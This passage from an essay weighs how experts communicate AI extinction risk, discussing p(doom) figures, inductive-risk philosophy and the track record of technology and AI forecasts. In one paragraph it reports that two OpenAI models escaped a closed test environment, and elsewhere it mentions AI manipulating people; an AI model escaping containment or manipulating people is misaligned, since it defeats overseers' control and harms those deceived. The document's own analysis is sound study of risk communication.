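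A person can consistently say that nobody can estimate a risk and that 1% is a foolish estimate. They may know too little to choose between 5% and 30% but still think that an estimate of 1% would require knowledge nobody has. Hinton seems to have a wide range in mind that includes 10%, but he didn't endorse "greater than 10%", which Derbyshire had asked about.

### What insiders know

Hubinger's post combines a first-hand report with a forecast. He describes his own workplace and job when he writes that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence. His 10% figure is a judgement about the future of the world, on which he has much less authority. Even without that figure, the post gives readers information that an outsider could hardly have provided.

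Other insiders have reported on their work without giving a p(doom). Two days before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in an essay summarised by Financial Express that OpenAI's internal results had made him more confident that the current pace of progress could lead to recursive self-improvement. He also didn't believe any laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling AI at full speed indefinitely. Outsiders can't see those internal results, so Pachocki's account is useful even to someone who disagrees with his conclusions.

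Coxon's main claim was that executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press but express fear in private. Several people supported him. Anna Wang, who works at Anthropic and used to work at Google DeepMind, wrote that the worry was common among her peers. Alex Turner, who had left DeepMind in June, wrote that his job had been to think about how to stop AI from killing everyone. Samuel Marks of Anthropic wrote that the more senior employees are, the more worried they are. If he is right, critics can't attribute the alarm to Coxon's youth, though Marks was giving an impression, not survey results.

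Testimony of this kind would be more useful with details. Fortune (2026) complained that Coxon gave no example of a warning sign that managers had ignored, and quoted the journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused him of "vagueposting". This is a good criticism, because a regulator would want to know which test results caused concern and who dismissed them. But it implies that Coxon should have said more, whereas other critics wanted him to say less.

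Experts also influence people by keeping quiet, because people take their silence as a sign that nothing is wrong. Suppose an official thinks a serious danger and a slight one are equally likely. She expects researchers to speak up about a serious danger, so she puts the chance of hearing nothing at 10% if the danger is serious and 90% if it is slight. If she hears nothing, she should lower her probability of a serious danger from 50% to 10%. But if the researchers had all decided not to speak without firm evidence, she would have heard nothing in either case. Her probability should then have stayed at 50%, but she will mistakenly lower it to 10% unless she knows about their decision.

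### How likely a danger must be to justify a warning

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists can't avoid moral judgements when they decide whether to accept a hypothesis. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so scientists have to decide how much is enough, and that depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. For example, people should demand much stronger evidence that a drug is free of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers now call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

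The same reasoning applies to warnings. Let C be the harm done by a false alarm, L the loss that a warning would prevent if the danger is real, and p the probability that it is real. On average, a warning does more good than harm when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, or equivalently when

p > C / (C + L)

If L is 999 times as large as C, a probability above 0.1% is enough to justify a warning. An expert can therefore think a catastrophe almost certainly won't happen and still be right to warn people about it.

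But a single expert's warning seldom prevents a catastrophe, even when the danger is real. If the warning has a one in a hundred chance of preventing it, L is a hundred times smaller and the probability needed rises from 0.1% to about 9%. The argument for speaking out is stronger for an insider whose employer or government might listen than for someone repeating what many others have said.

Richard Jeffrey, a philosopher of probability, replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists should report probabilities instead of accepting or rejecting hypotheses, and leave the decisions to the people who have to make them. A batch of polio vaccine might be safe enough to give to animals but not to children, and the scientist who tests it can't know every way others will use her result. If she reports a probability, each of them can apply their own standard.

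Hubinger's post comes fairly close to what Jeffrey recommended, since it gives a probability and a time period and proposes no policy. Coxon judged that the companies were behaving irresponsibly, a judgement that depends on how much risk he thinks they may impose on others. But Jeffrey's division of labour doesn't settle whether a scientist should volunteer a probability that nobody asked for. Publishing one has consequences, so Rudner's question about how serious a mistake would be applies to it too.

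Rudner anticipated the suggestion that scientists should only report probabilities, and answered that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that it is the right one. Jeffrey replied that a person can have a degree of belief without accepting any claim about what it should be. Heather Douglas, a philosopher of science, later gave a more practical argument for Rudner's side. She described pathologists who counted different numbers of tumours on the same slides of rat livers from a study of the chemical dioxin. A pathologist who mainly fears missing a poison may count the doubtful cases as tumours, while one who mainly fears a needless ban may not. Their values can therefore affect the data before anyone calculates a probability.

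Forecasts of extinction depend on doubtful cases much more than the dioxin study did. Carlsmith, for example, had nothing like a slide to examine when he judged how hard it would be to build safe systems. If Douglas is right, the outcome an expert most fears probably influences her p(doom) somewhat, even if she is only trying to report it.

Douglas also set a limit on how scientists should use their values. They may consider the harm of a mistake when deciding how much evidence is enough, but they should not treat that harm as evidence. For example, an expert who believes the risk is 1% may decide that this justifies a public warning, but she should not say it is 10% to get more attention.

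In October, Hinton put the chance of extinction in the coming decades at 10% to 20%, according to a report by the Chinese news site ifeng on his interview with the *Guardian*. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had complained in September that Hinton's number was based on neither science nor research. Hinton replied that he wasn't predicting anything and gave the number to show that the danger was serious. He said that if someone told you a car had a 10% chance of overturning, you wouldn't get into it.

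The car example is a good argument for taking a 10% risk seriously, but it isn't evidence that the risk is 10%. If Hinton means only "this is serious", officials can't use his figure for decisions that depend on whether the risk is 10% or 2%. His statements are also only loosely consistent. Suppose the chance of extinction is 10% in the next decade and at most 20% over, say, three decades. Then, if humanity survives the first decade, the chance over the following two combined is at most about 11%. He may think the danger is concentrated in the next ten years, but more likely he doesn't intend such precision. He has told CNN, according to IBTimes Australia, that people who give these probabilities are making a wild guess.

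### Experts who understate

Experts can also err by being too cautious. In *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* (2013), Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues compared climate scientists' predictions with later observations. They found that the scientists had underestimated several important effects of warming and overestimated others less often, although critics had often accused them of alarmism. They suggested that scientists who value restraint and moderation tend to find a dramatic result harder to believe, or to publish, than a less dramatic one.

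In 2007 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. This range left out any future speeding-up of the flow of ice into the sea, including from the West Antarctic ice sheet, because scientists didn't understand the process well enough to quantify it. The report stated the omission, but a reader who missed it could easily take 59 centimetres as the worst case. When experts leave a poorly understood danger out of an estimate, people may treat it as zero.

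Coxon described something similar when he wrote that senior people "couch their phrasing" for the press, but the comparison with climate science is limited. Brysse and colleagues could check the climate predictions against measurements, and they examined selected cases in a field with strong habits of restraint. AI researchers work for companies that compete for money and attention, and their habits may be quite different. Still, the climate cases show that experts can understate a danger for years without meaning to, so it is not safe to assume that their public statements always exaggerate.

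### Warnings without a number

The best-known warning from AI experts contains no probability. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, released a statement that begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compares the risk to pandemics and nuclear war. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, notes that hundreds of researchers and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed it.

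The Center wrote in its introduction to the statement that experts found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to show how many of them shared those concerns. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, told the *New York Times* that adding a long list of proposed measures would have diluted the message. Including a probability would likely have caused the same problem. Yoshua Bengio, who signed, has put the chance of a global AI catastrophe at 20%, and other signatories might have objected to any figure above 1%. They could all agree that the risk deserved priority even if they disagreed about its probability.

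This made the statement easy to sign but hard to interpret. "Global priority" combines a belief about how likely extinction is with a view about which problems matter most, and Jeffrey wanted scientists to keep the two apart. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), critics of the statement granted that recent advances had perhaps made a rogue AI more likely, but they weren't convinced that preventing one was a global priority. Readers couldn't tell from the statement whether its signatories thought extinction more likely than these critics did or ranked the world's problems differently.

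AI company staff have issued other warnings without numbers. In July 2026, according to Fortune (2026), more than 1,100 of them asked the American government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development, after two OpenAI models had reportedly escaped from a closed test environment. In September Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that he didn't know his own probability of literal extinction, but that humanity would be quite lucky to avoid all the bad outcomes at the current pace. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes a conditional forecast from Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and had just joined its board. He expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment, and thinks most people could then die.

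Gold would prefer all AI researchers to speak this way. He accepts that AI poses serious risks, that experts should explain publicly how things could go wrong, and that private probabilities can help people compare their beliefs. But he argues that when someone with a title like "alignment science lead" says 10%, most listeners will assume the figure comes from data or a tested model. Epidemiologists in the Covid-19 pandemic could study earlier outbreaks and known biological mechanisms, while Hubinger has nothing comparable. Gold goes further than Narayanan and Kapoor, who don't ask safety advocates to stop using probabilities.

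Gold is right that a bare "10%" can look better founded than it is. Hubinger did write "I personally think", but he gave no reasons for choosing 10% over 2%. Leaving the number out, though, makes the claim vague. The word "could" in Coxon's post is compatible with almost any probability above zero, so it has the same fault as the phrase "serious possibility", which Sherman Kent regretted. It also didn't protect Coxon from being accused of spreading fear. An expert could answer most of Gold's objection by giving the number, the reasons for it, and a plain statement that it is a guess, as Carlsmith more or less did.

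### Authority outside one's own field

Gold also doubts that Hubinger and Coxon are experts on extinction, since neither has ten years of professional experience or broad knowledge of biology, infrastructure or government. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne named the general problem in *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019). A trespasser is an expert in one field who judges questions in another without the evidence or skills to do so. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, a great chemist who promoted large doses of vitamin C as a medical treatment. Both listeners and the expert may fail to notice where the expert's knowledge stops.

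Many questions belong to several fields, and Ballantyne calls these "hybridized". Whether AI will cause human extinction is one of them. To judge its probability, a person has to know something about how fast AI will improve, whether people can control very capable systems, and whether such systems could kill everyone. Hubinger's work bears directly on control, but it gives him no special knowledge of how diseases spread or power grids fail.

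Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, thinks most of the researchers who spoke out in September know very little about the areas from which they expect catastrophe to come, according to Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*. Cantrill (2026), in *The contagion of fear*, similarly objects that Coxon mentioned attacks on critical infrastructure and "extinction-level bioweapons" without being an expert on either.

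If experts could speak only within their own fields, nobody could speak about the overall risk, because no one is an expert on every part of it. Michael Vermeer studies the security risks of new technologies at RAND, so he is better placed than Hubinger to judge whether a pathogen could kill everyone, but not necessarily to judge what a superintelligent system might do with one. Experts should therefore say which parts of the question they know about. Hubinger could then speak with authority about the lack of an alignment plan and present the other judgements behind his 10% estimate as an informed citizen's opinion.

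In September, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, wrote to its president about AI. Green (2026), in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, says that mathematicians can see "independently, and very clearly" that people should be very worried about the speed of development. Mathematicians do have direct evidence about the speed, since AI systems have been solving problems in their field that they had been unable to solve for years. The signatories also kept some distance from the industry. Terence Tao, who supports the letter and hosted Green's post, could not sign because he has worked with AI companies.

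The mathematicians' independence helps to counter the suspicion that AI companies invented the danger to advertise their products. But AI's rapid progress in mathematics is mainly evidence about how capable it will become, and much weaker evidence about whether people can control it. The mathematicians therefore had little more basis than other well-informed people for judging the chance of extinction.

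### The costs of fear

Cantrill, a computer engineer, bases his case for restraint on a prank he played in his first year at university. He and some friends walked into a crowded computer room and announced that a virus was spreading through the machines. Students screamed and pulled out cables, and some who switched off their computers lost work in the week before final exams. When the pranksters admitted they had made it up, some students didn't believe them.

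He concludes that fear spreads more easily than the evidence that follows it, and that experts should be most careful when they raise an alarm, because ordinary people can't check claims about language models or bioweapons and have to trust the experts. He notes that parents who hear Hubinger's estimate will take it to mean that a newborn has a more than 10% chance of being killed by AI before middle school.

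The story shows that a false alarm can do harm that a later correction won't undo. But Cantrill knew there was no virus, and he accepts that Coxon is probably afraid himself. A student who honestly thought she had seen a virus spreading would have had good reason to warn the room, even if she was wrong. She would still have owed the others a calm account of what she had seen, and this is the part of Cantrill's argument that applies to Coxon and Hubinger.

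Cantrill also worries that frightened experts treat one another's fear as evidence. Suppose a listener thinks a researcher is twice as likely to raise the alarm if the danger is serious as if it is slight. If ten researchers raise the alarm and each reached that view independently, she should multiply her odds that the danger is serious by 2^10, or about 1,000. If nine of them got their fear from the tenth, she should multiply her odds by only 2. The researchers who supported Coxon work in a few companies and read one another's posts, so the right figure is probably much closer to 2 than to 1,000. Experts could help by saying which of their reasons they worked out themselves.

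Warnings about AI risk can also draw attention away from other problems. *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) argues that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms such as job losses and environmental damage from data centres. Harford adds that the most dangerous risks are those people stop watching because they are worrying about something else, and he mentions nuclear war and pandemics. Neither source measures how much attention AI has taken from these problems. Some of the attention to AI may even help with them, since safeguards against an AI-designed disease would also protect people against a natural one.

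Cantrill quotes the astronomer Carl Sagan's maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* applies it to AI using a case from 1942, when scientists planning the first atomic bomb wondered whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated that the reaction could not release energy faster than the air would lose it, and the first test went ahead three years later.

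The physicists were admirably careful, but their example doesn't quite support Cantrill. The bomb's designers had to satisfy themselves that the atmosphere wouldn't burn, and Rudner later wondered how sure they had needed to be. Nobody required the people who raised the question to prove that it would burn before taking them seriously. By the same standard, AI companies would have to show that a system was safe before building it. The case does support demanding analysis, but this is hard to provide for AI because no one has equations for the behaviour of a superintelligent system.

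Cantrill doubts that AI will cause human extinction, arguing that intelligence alone can't act on the physical world. Robots can't yet do what the scenarios require, and computers control only what people let them control. Hinton answers that an AI system could cause chaos "just by talking to people", who would then do the physical work. Cantrill knows a great deal about the machines, but this disagreement is mostly about how easily a very persuasive system could manipulate humans.

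### Tsimerman, Klainerman and Gowers

Jacob Tsimerman received a Fields Medal, perhaps the most prestigious prize in mathematics, in July 2026. He announced that he would join OpenAI's safety team, and the next day he told Understanding AI, in *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, that he was using his new publicity to direct people into AI safety. He also felt "quite confident" that AI would very shortly become much better than humans at what professional mathematicians currently do. Instead of going to OpenAI, he founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI) in September with Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher at Berkeley. Allyn Jackson reports in *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit* ("I fear for our safety") that MAISI plans to employ dozens of theorists and started with $10 million from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy).

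Sergiu Klainerman, who works on the mathematics of black holes, thinks Tsimerman has misused his authority in forecasting AI's effect on mathematics. In a lecture that July, Tsimerman predicted that within a few years AI would produce proofs and also propose new conjectures and insightful definitions. Klainerman calls such predictions as irresponsible as saying that AI will soon kill everyone. He objects that Tsimerman made them with full confidence, backed by a new Fields Medal, and that they demoralise young mathematicians who are deciding whether to stay in the field.

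The harm to young mathematicians may be real, but it isn't evidence that the forecast is false. If the forecast is true, they need to know before they spend ten years training for work that machines will do. Klainerman's stronger argument is that proving famous conjectures is only part of mathematics. AI has done well on problems that people had already stated, in fields with a large literature to search, but this doesn't show that it can invent new concepts or open up new fields. Forecasters who expect it to do so should explain why.

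Klainerman also makes forecasts. He expects that, for the foreseeable future, humans will make the major improvements in AI that need new ideas, and he tells young mathematicians that an exciting new stage is beginning. Much of his argument concerns machine learning, the origin of life and the nature of consciousness, which are as far from his own research as AI forecasting is from Tsimerman's. If he is wrong, students who believed him will have chosen the wrong career. Tsimerman's forecast is at least easier to test than any forecast of extinction, because by about 2030 people will be able to see whether AI systems are proposing conjectures and definitions that mathematicians find useful.

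Timothy Gowers, who won a Fields Medal in 1998, has been more cautious but not silent. In September 2026, 25 Fields medallists signed a letter about what they called a "severe misalignment" between the technology industry and mathematics. *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* (Howlett) describes the letter as a protest about AI's effect on their discipline, so Gowers's refusal to sign isn't evidence of his view of extinction. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) agrees that mathematics faces a crisis. He objects mainly to a passage that makes conceptual understanding the primary goal and problem-solving a means to it. Some mathematicians have the opposite priorities, and he didn't want to tell them, or himself, that their temperament was wrong. He also feared that the community might become bitterly divided.

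He therefore published his own statement, which let him agree with part of the letter and explain where he differed. Signing the letter would have expressed only agreement. He also disclosed that OpenAI has given him early access to some of its models and free use of others, but has never paid him. Readers can use this to judge how far to trust him.

Gowers agreed to join MAISI's scientific advisory panel when Tsimerman asked him. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), he explains that he isn't an expert and wasn't as worried as Tsimerman. He joined because he didn't know how worried he ought to be, and because so much is at stake that he wants as many people as possible to think about it. He notes that if mathematicians could cut the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives on average.

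This applies Rudner's argument to research instead of warnings. It takes much less evidence to justify studying a danger than frightening people about it, because a needless study wastes only some money and effort. The reduction of 0.1 percentage points is a guess, as Gowers's "if" shows, but even one a thousand times smaller would save about eight thousand lives on average.

Gowers also says he had avoided the subject because he was afraid that thinking about it would force him to accept responsibilities he didn't want. He wondered whether, if he came to believe that AI had a 30% chance of killing everyone within five years, he could look his young grandson in the face without making a big effort to prevent it. For years he had relied on the first objections that came to mind, for example that an AI system would need desires before it could want to kill anyone. He now thinks that people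 who use such objections should at least learn the standard replies. His account suggests another reason not to treat experts' silence as reassurance, since some of them may have chosen not to think about the risk.

### Experts who call the risk negligible

Most of the case for restraint also applies to experts who tell the public not to worry, since they too rely on authority from their own fields. The computer scientist Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, states flatly that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot create superintelligent AI. That forecast needs evidence as much as Hubinger's does. Jensen Huang has said that Hinton's predictions are all wrong, though it is too early for Hinton's prediction about extinction to have failed. Huang also sells chips to AI developers, so anyone who discounts a warning because it might benefit Anthropic should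 discount his reassurance too.

The threshold for a warning also applies to a reassurance. If a missed danger would do 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, telling people to relax does more good than harm only if the risk is below 1%. An expert who finds Hubinger's 10% far too high but can't rule out a 2% risk has good reason to criticise his estimate, but not to tell the public that they are safe.

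Sceptics can reply that extinction should be given a lower starting probability than survival, because it requires every event in a long series to happen. Most predictions of the end of the world have also been wrong. These are fair reasons to begin with a low estimate, but they don't show how low it should be, and the difference between 2% and 0.01% matters a great deal to a government.

The Los Angeles Times reports that Vermeer, a RAND researcher, calls extinction forecasts "prophecies" because each depends on critical assumptions that nobody can test. He and his colleagues studied how AI might cause extinction through nuclear weapons, pathogens or deliberate changes to the climate. They found that anyone attempting this would have to overcome significant constraints, but that such threats "cannot be ruled out". The newspaper's columnist drew on this work to argue that AI is not poised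 to extinguish humankind, which is a stronger claim than the researchers made.

Criticising a forecast takes less evidence than making the opposite forecast. Much of what Cantrill wrote only criticises Coxon's forecast, so he could be right that Coxon lacks evidence even if Coxon turns out to be right about the danger. Marcus criticises Coxon without reassuring readers. He thinks Coxon exaggerates what AI is likely to do soon, but calls Coxon's account of the two companies plausible and disturbing.

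Hubinger's remark that current models pose a low risk is better supported than either his 10% estimate or the flat denials, because people can test current models. The remark is only as reliable as those tests, and the risk will need to be reassessed for each new model.

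## How accurate experts have been about technology and AI

Hubinger's 10% and Newport's flat denial both concern a technology that doesn't exist yet, so nobody can score either. But experts have made thousands of older forecasts about politics, technology and AI, and researchers have checked many against what happened. The results show that experts are often overconfident. It is much harder to tell from these results whether today's experts overstate or understate the danger of AI.

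### Ranges that are too narrow

In the usual laboratory test of overconfidence, experimenters ask a question, such as how long the Nile is, and tell participants to give a range that they are 90% sure contains the answer. In experiments that Joshua Klayman, Jack Soll and colleagues published in 1999, fewer than half of the ranges contained the correct answer.

Practice reduces overconfidence but doesn't eliminate it. Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked business students for ranges wide enough that only 2% of the answers should fall outside them, but 34% did. After the students had seen their results and tried again with new questions, 19% still did.

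Experts also give ranges that are too narrow when they make predictions in their own fields. Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey (2013) collected more than 13,000 stock market forecasts from the chief financial officers of American companies. The executives' 80% ranges for the coming year's return contained the actual return only 36% of the time. Craig McKenzie and colleagues (2008) found a likely reason when they compared information technology professionals with students. The professionals' best guesses about their industry were closer to the truth, but their ranges were also narrower, so the ranges missed the true value about as often as the students' did.

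People are much less overconfident when they choose between two answers and say how sure they are than when they give a range. Klayman and colleagues found them only slightly overconfident on two-choice questions. A prediction that AGI will arrive between 2030 and 2045 resembles the ranges in these experiments, so readers have good reason to widen it. A p(doom) is closer to a two-choice answer, which suggests a smaller correction. But correcting overconfidence on a two-choice question means moving towards 50%, and for extinction nobody knows which figure to move towards.

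### Tetlock's political experts

Over almost 20 years, Philip Tetlock collected forecasts of real events from 284 experts in fields such as political science, economics and journalism, then waited to see what happened. Collins explains in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that they rated three possible outcomes for each question on a scale from 0 to 10. For example, a government might lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election. Having three ratings per question probably explains why accounts of the study give different totals for the number of predictions. Cato Unbound gives about 28,000, while a review of Tetlock's later book *Superforecasting* gives 82,361, roughly three times as many.

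The average expert did only slightly better than random guessing, and slightly worse than a simple rule that predicted more of the same. About 15% of the events that experts gave little or no chance happened, and about 27% of the events they considered certain did not. The coarse rating scale may explain a little of this, since experts who kept to whole numbers had to rate a 4% chance as 0 or 1. But rounding could account for at most about five percentage points of either figure.

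Tetlock found that "hedgehogs", experts who explained most events with one big idea, predicted events less accurately than random guessing would have. "Foxes", who drew on many ideas and doubted all of them a little, did better.

Tetlock and colleagues (2023), in *Long range subjective probability*, complain that reviewers eager to expose false expertise often exaggerated experts' failures. They scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons or change their borders, some of which couldn't be checked until 2022. Specialists beat non-specialists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Expertise can therefore improve forecasts up to 25 years ahead, but only on some subjects, and these results don't show whether AI is more like nuclear weapons or borders in this respect.

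### Old forecasts of new technology

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions that Americans made in those years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Specialists predicted developments in their own fields no better than other people did, and general technical expertise helped only a little, if at all. Predictions about the effects of technologies were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technologies themselves.

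In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by 2000. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002), a panel of eight experts graded the list and judged about 45% of the forecasts accurate. Kahn and Wiener were right that businesses would use computers everywhere and that satellites would broadcast directly to homes. They were wrong about human hibernation and using nuclear explosives for mining.

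How overconfident Kahn and Wiener were depends on how likely they thought the 100 innovations on their main list were. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on the list, which might mean only that they thought most of the innovations had a good chance. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, uses a second list, of "less likely" innovations, to estimate the probabilities they had in mind. Kahn and Wiener described these as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, which implies probabilities between about 17% and 83%. They must therefore have given everything on the main list more than 83%. If they had been well calibrated, at least 83 or so of the 100 innovations should have arrived, but only about 45 did.

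The 1967 forecasts about computers and communication were about 80% correct, but in every other field fewer than half were correct. Albright thinks this is because computers were already becoming steadily cheaper and more capable, so forecasters could extend the trend.

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, found a similar difference. They took 81 forecasts about the year 2020 from five sources from the 1990s, including an adventure novel. Ten senior US Army scientists graded the forecasts' accuracy from 0 to 1, and the average was 0.76. Forecasts about sensors, communications and other ways of handling information averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. AI is an information technology, so this is a reason to expect better forecasts of its abilities, though less clearly of its effects on the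 physical world.

The broadest of these reviews, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), found forecasts to be much less accurate. It checked 435 forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead, on subjects from population to spaceflight, and about 35% succeeded. A forecast counted as successful if the event came within 30% of the forecast period either side of the predicted date. For example, an event predicted in 1990 for 2000 had to happen between 1997 and 2003.

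| Review | Forecasts | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wise | American predictions, 1890–1940 | Fulfilled, or on the way to it | Under half |
| Albright | 100 innovations by 2000 | Judges' average rating was "good" or better | About 45% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies by 2020 | A working system existed anywhere in the world, with partial credit | 76% |
| Mullins | 435 events, at least ten years ahead | The event came close to the predicted date | About 35% |

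Mullins compared forecasting methods and found that forecasters who extended numerical trends succeeded 48% of the time. Those who relied on expert opinion succeeded 16% of the time, less than the 21% Mullins estimated for random guesses.

However, 60 of the 61 forecasts from expert opinion came from a single 1964 RAND report, so the low figure may reflect that report more than experts in general. Mullins's statistics don't support her conclusion that every method, including expert opinion, beat guessing. She tested whether each method was significantly *worse* than guessing, found that none was, and treated this as evidence that all of them were better.

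She also reports that the predicted dates were equally likely to be too early or too late, but she calculated this from only the 236 forecasts whose events had happened. This excludes forecasts of events that still hadn't happened, and the most over-optimistic forecasts usually fail in that way.

### Vague wording and hindsight

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) asked how much his employer, Open Philanthropy, should rely on forecasts of ten years or more. He concluded that he could learn very little from old forecasts.

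Many past technology forecasts are too vague to grade. In 1964, forecasters predicted that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. They were right if "wide access" means thousands of people, but decades too early if it means billions. Another forecast from the same year was that "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" would exist by 2000. It is unclear whether a chess computer would qualify, or whether anything built by 2000 would.

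Graders have to interpret forecasts after they know what happened, which gives them many chances to be generous. One of the best-rated items on Kahn and Wiener's list was "multiple applications" for lasers, in sensing, cutting, communication and several other uses. A judge who had seen lasers in shops and hospitals would call that a success, but it is hard to imagine what would have made it a failure. Kott and Perconti acknowledge that their assessors had to guess what the forecasters had meant. Their accuracy figure rises from 76% to 89% under a more generous standard, which counts a forecast as correct if it pointed to a promising direction for research.

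Muehlhauser also objects that old forecasters seldom said how confident they were. When they did, Kott and Perconti removed the hedge, so a forecast that a technology might exist by 2020 if research went well became a forecast that it *would* exist. This makes the forecasts easier to grade but their calibration impossible to measure. The forecasters were almost perfectly calibrated if they were about 75% sure of each technology, but badly overconfident if they were 95% sure.

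Success rates also depend on how hard the forecasts were. Kott and Perconti cite a 1981 study in which experts predicted which of 18 possible developments in mental health care would happen. They were right about 13 of them, or 72%, but someone tossing a coin for each one would do at least as well about one time in twenty. On his blog, Cold Takes, Karnofsky calls the record of three famous science-fiction writers "fine" because Isaac Asimov got about half of his predictions right, many of them far from obvious, while Robert Heinlein got about 35% right. It is hard to say whether half is good without knowing how other well-read people of the time would have done.

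Reviews of this kind also leave out technologies that nobody predicted. Kott and Perconti counted the forecast technologies that failed to appear, but not those that appeared without a forecast. They consider failing to predict a technology just as serious a mistake, since it can leave a country facing a weapon it never prepared for, and officials worried about AI would probably agree.

Another problem with Mullins's study is that she treated every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen, which led to odd verdicts on forecasts about a quantity in a given year. Muehlhauser explains this in Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, a version of the review with fuller notes. He advises against drawing major conclusions from her results, although he commissioned them.

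### Predictions of AI that came too early

The best-known study of AI predictions, Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), has similar weaknesses. It analysed 95 predictions, made since 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third placed it between 15 and 25 years after the prediction. Predictions whose dates had already passed looked much like those that were still open, which suggests that people were choosing a date a comfortable number of years away and not learning from earlier failures.

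Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked like everyone else's. In 2016, Katja Grace of AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers, showed that this finding came from a spreadsheet error. Armstrong and Sotala had wrongly taken one column to show who was an expert, and they accepted the correction. So the study gives no good evidence on whether AI experts know more than other people about when human-level AI will arrive.

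Its other finding is also weaker evidence against forecasters than it seems. If people always predict that human-level AI is about twenty years away, their predictions will be wrong for a long time before later ones turn out to be right. A prediction made in 2010 that it was 15 to 25 years away covers 2025 to 2035, so it hasn't failed yet.

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work that a man could do. By 1985 they could do very little of it. In 1958 he and Allen Newell had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer did beat the world champion, but it took until 1997, almost four times as long as they expected.

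Hinton made a similar mistake about medicine. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Software can now spot many abnormalities in scans, but hospitals still have trouble finding enough radiologists. Hinton had assumed that employment would follow technical ability, but reading images is only part of a radiologist's job. He told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

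This error naturally makes people doubt Hinton's estimate of the risk of extinction, but it is a single case, and critics remember it because it was wrong. Sceptics have made memorable mistakes too. After the chess match in 1997, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat humans at the board game Go. A computer did so 19 years later. Hand-picked cases like these can't show which way experts usually err. To find that out, researchers need to choose the questions before anyone knows the answers.

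### Benchmarks that beat the forecasts

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, paid the company Hypermind to run contests in which experienced forecasters predicted the best AI scores on four benchmarks, or standard tests, in each of the next four years. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, and MMLU, the test of knowledge in 57 subjects. The other two tested whether systems could recognise actions in videos and whether they could classify images that someone had altered to fool them.

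The table compares the forecasters' central estimates for June 2022 with the best scores by that date.

| Benchmark | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Classifying altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The best system had scored about 7% on MATH when the contest began. The forecasters expected scores to pass 50% in 2025, which Steinhardt had thought surprisingly fast, but scores passed 50% in 2022. Two of the four results fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges, which is consistent with the laboratory experiments.

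These contests are better evidence than the old reviews because the forecasters gave probabilities and the questions were precise and fixed in advance by Steinhardt. But the four results aren't independent tests of whether people underestimate AI, because the two large surprises both came from language models, which were improving faster than almost anyone expected. Progress on altered images, where language models didn't help, was slower than forecast.

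The MATH result also depended heavily on one system. Google announced Minerva, a language model with extra training on mathematical text, in late June 2022. If it had announced the model a few weeks later, that year's forecasts would have looked much more accurate. A single release can make scores jump, so even good forecasters will sometimes miss by a lot. A few misses in the same direction therefore don't prove a lasting bias.

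### The record since 2025

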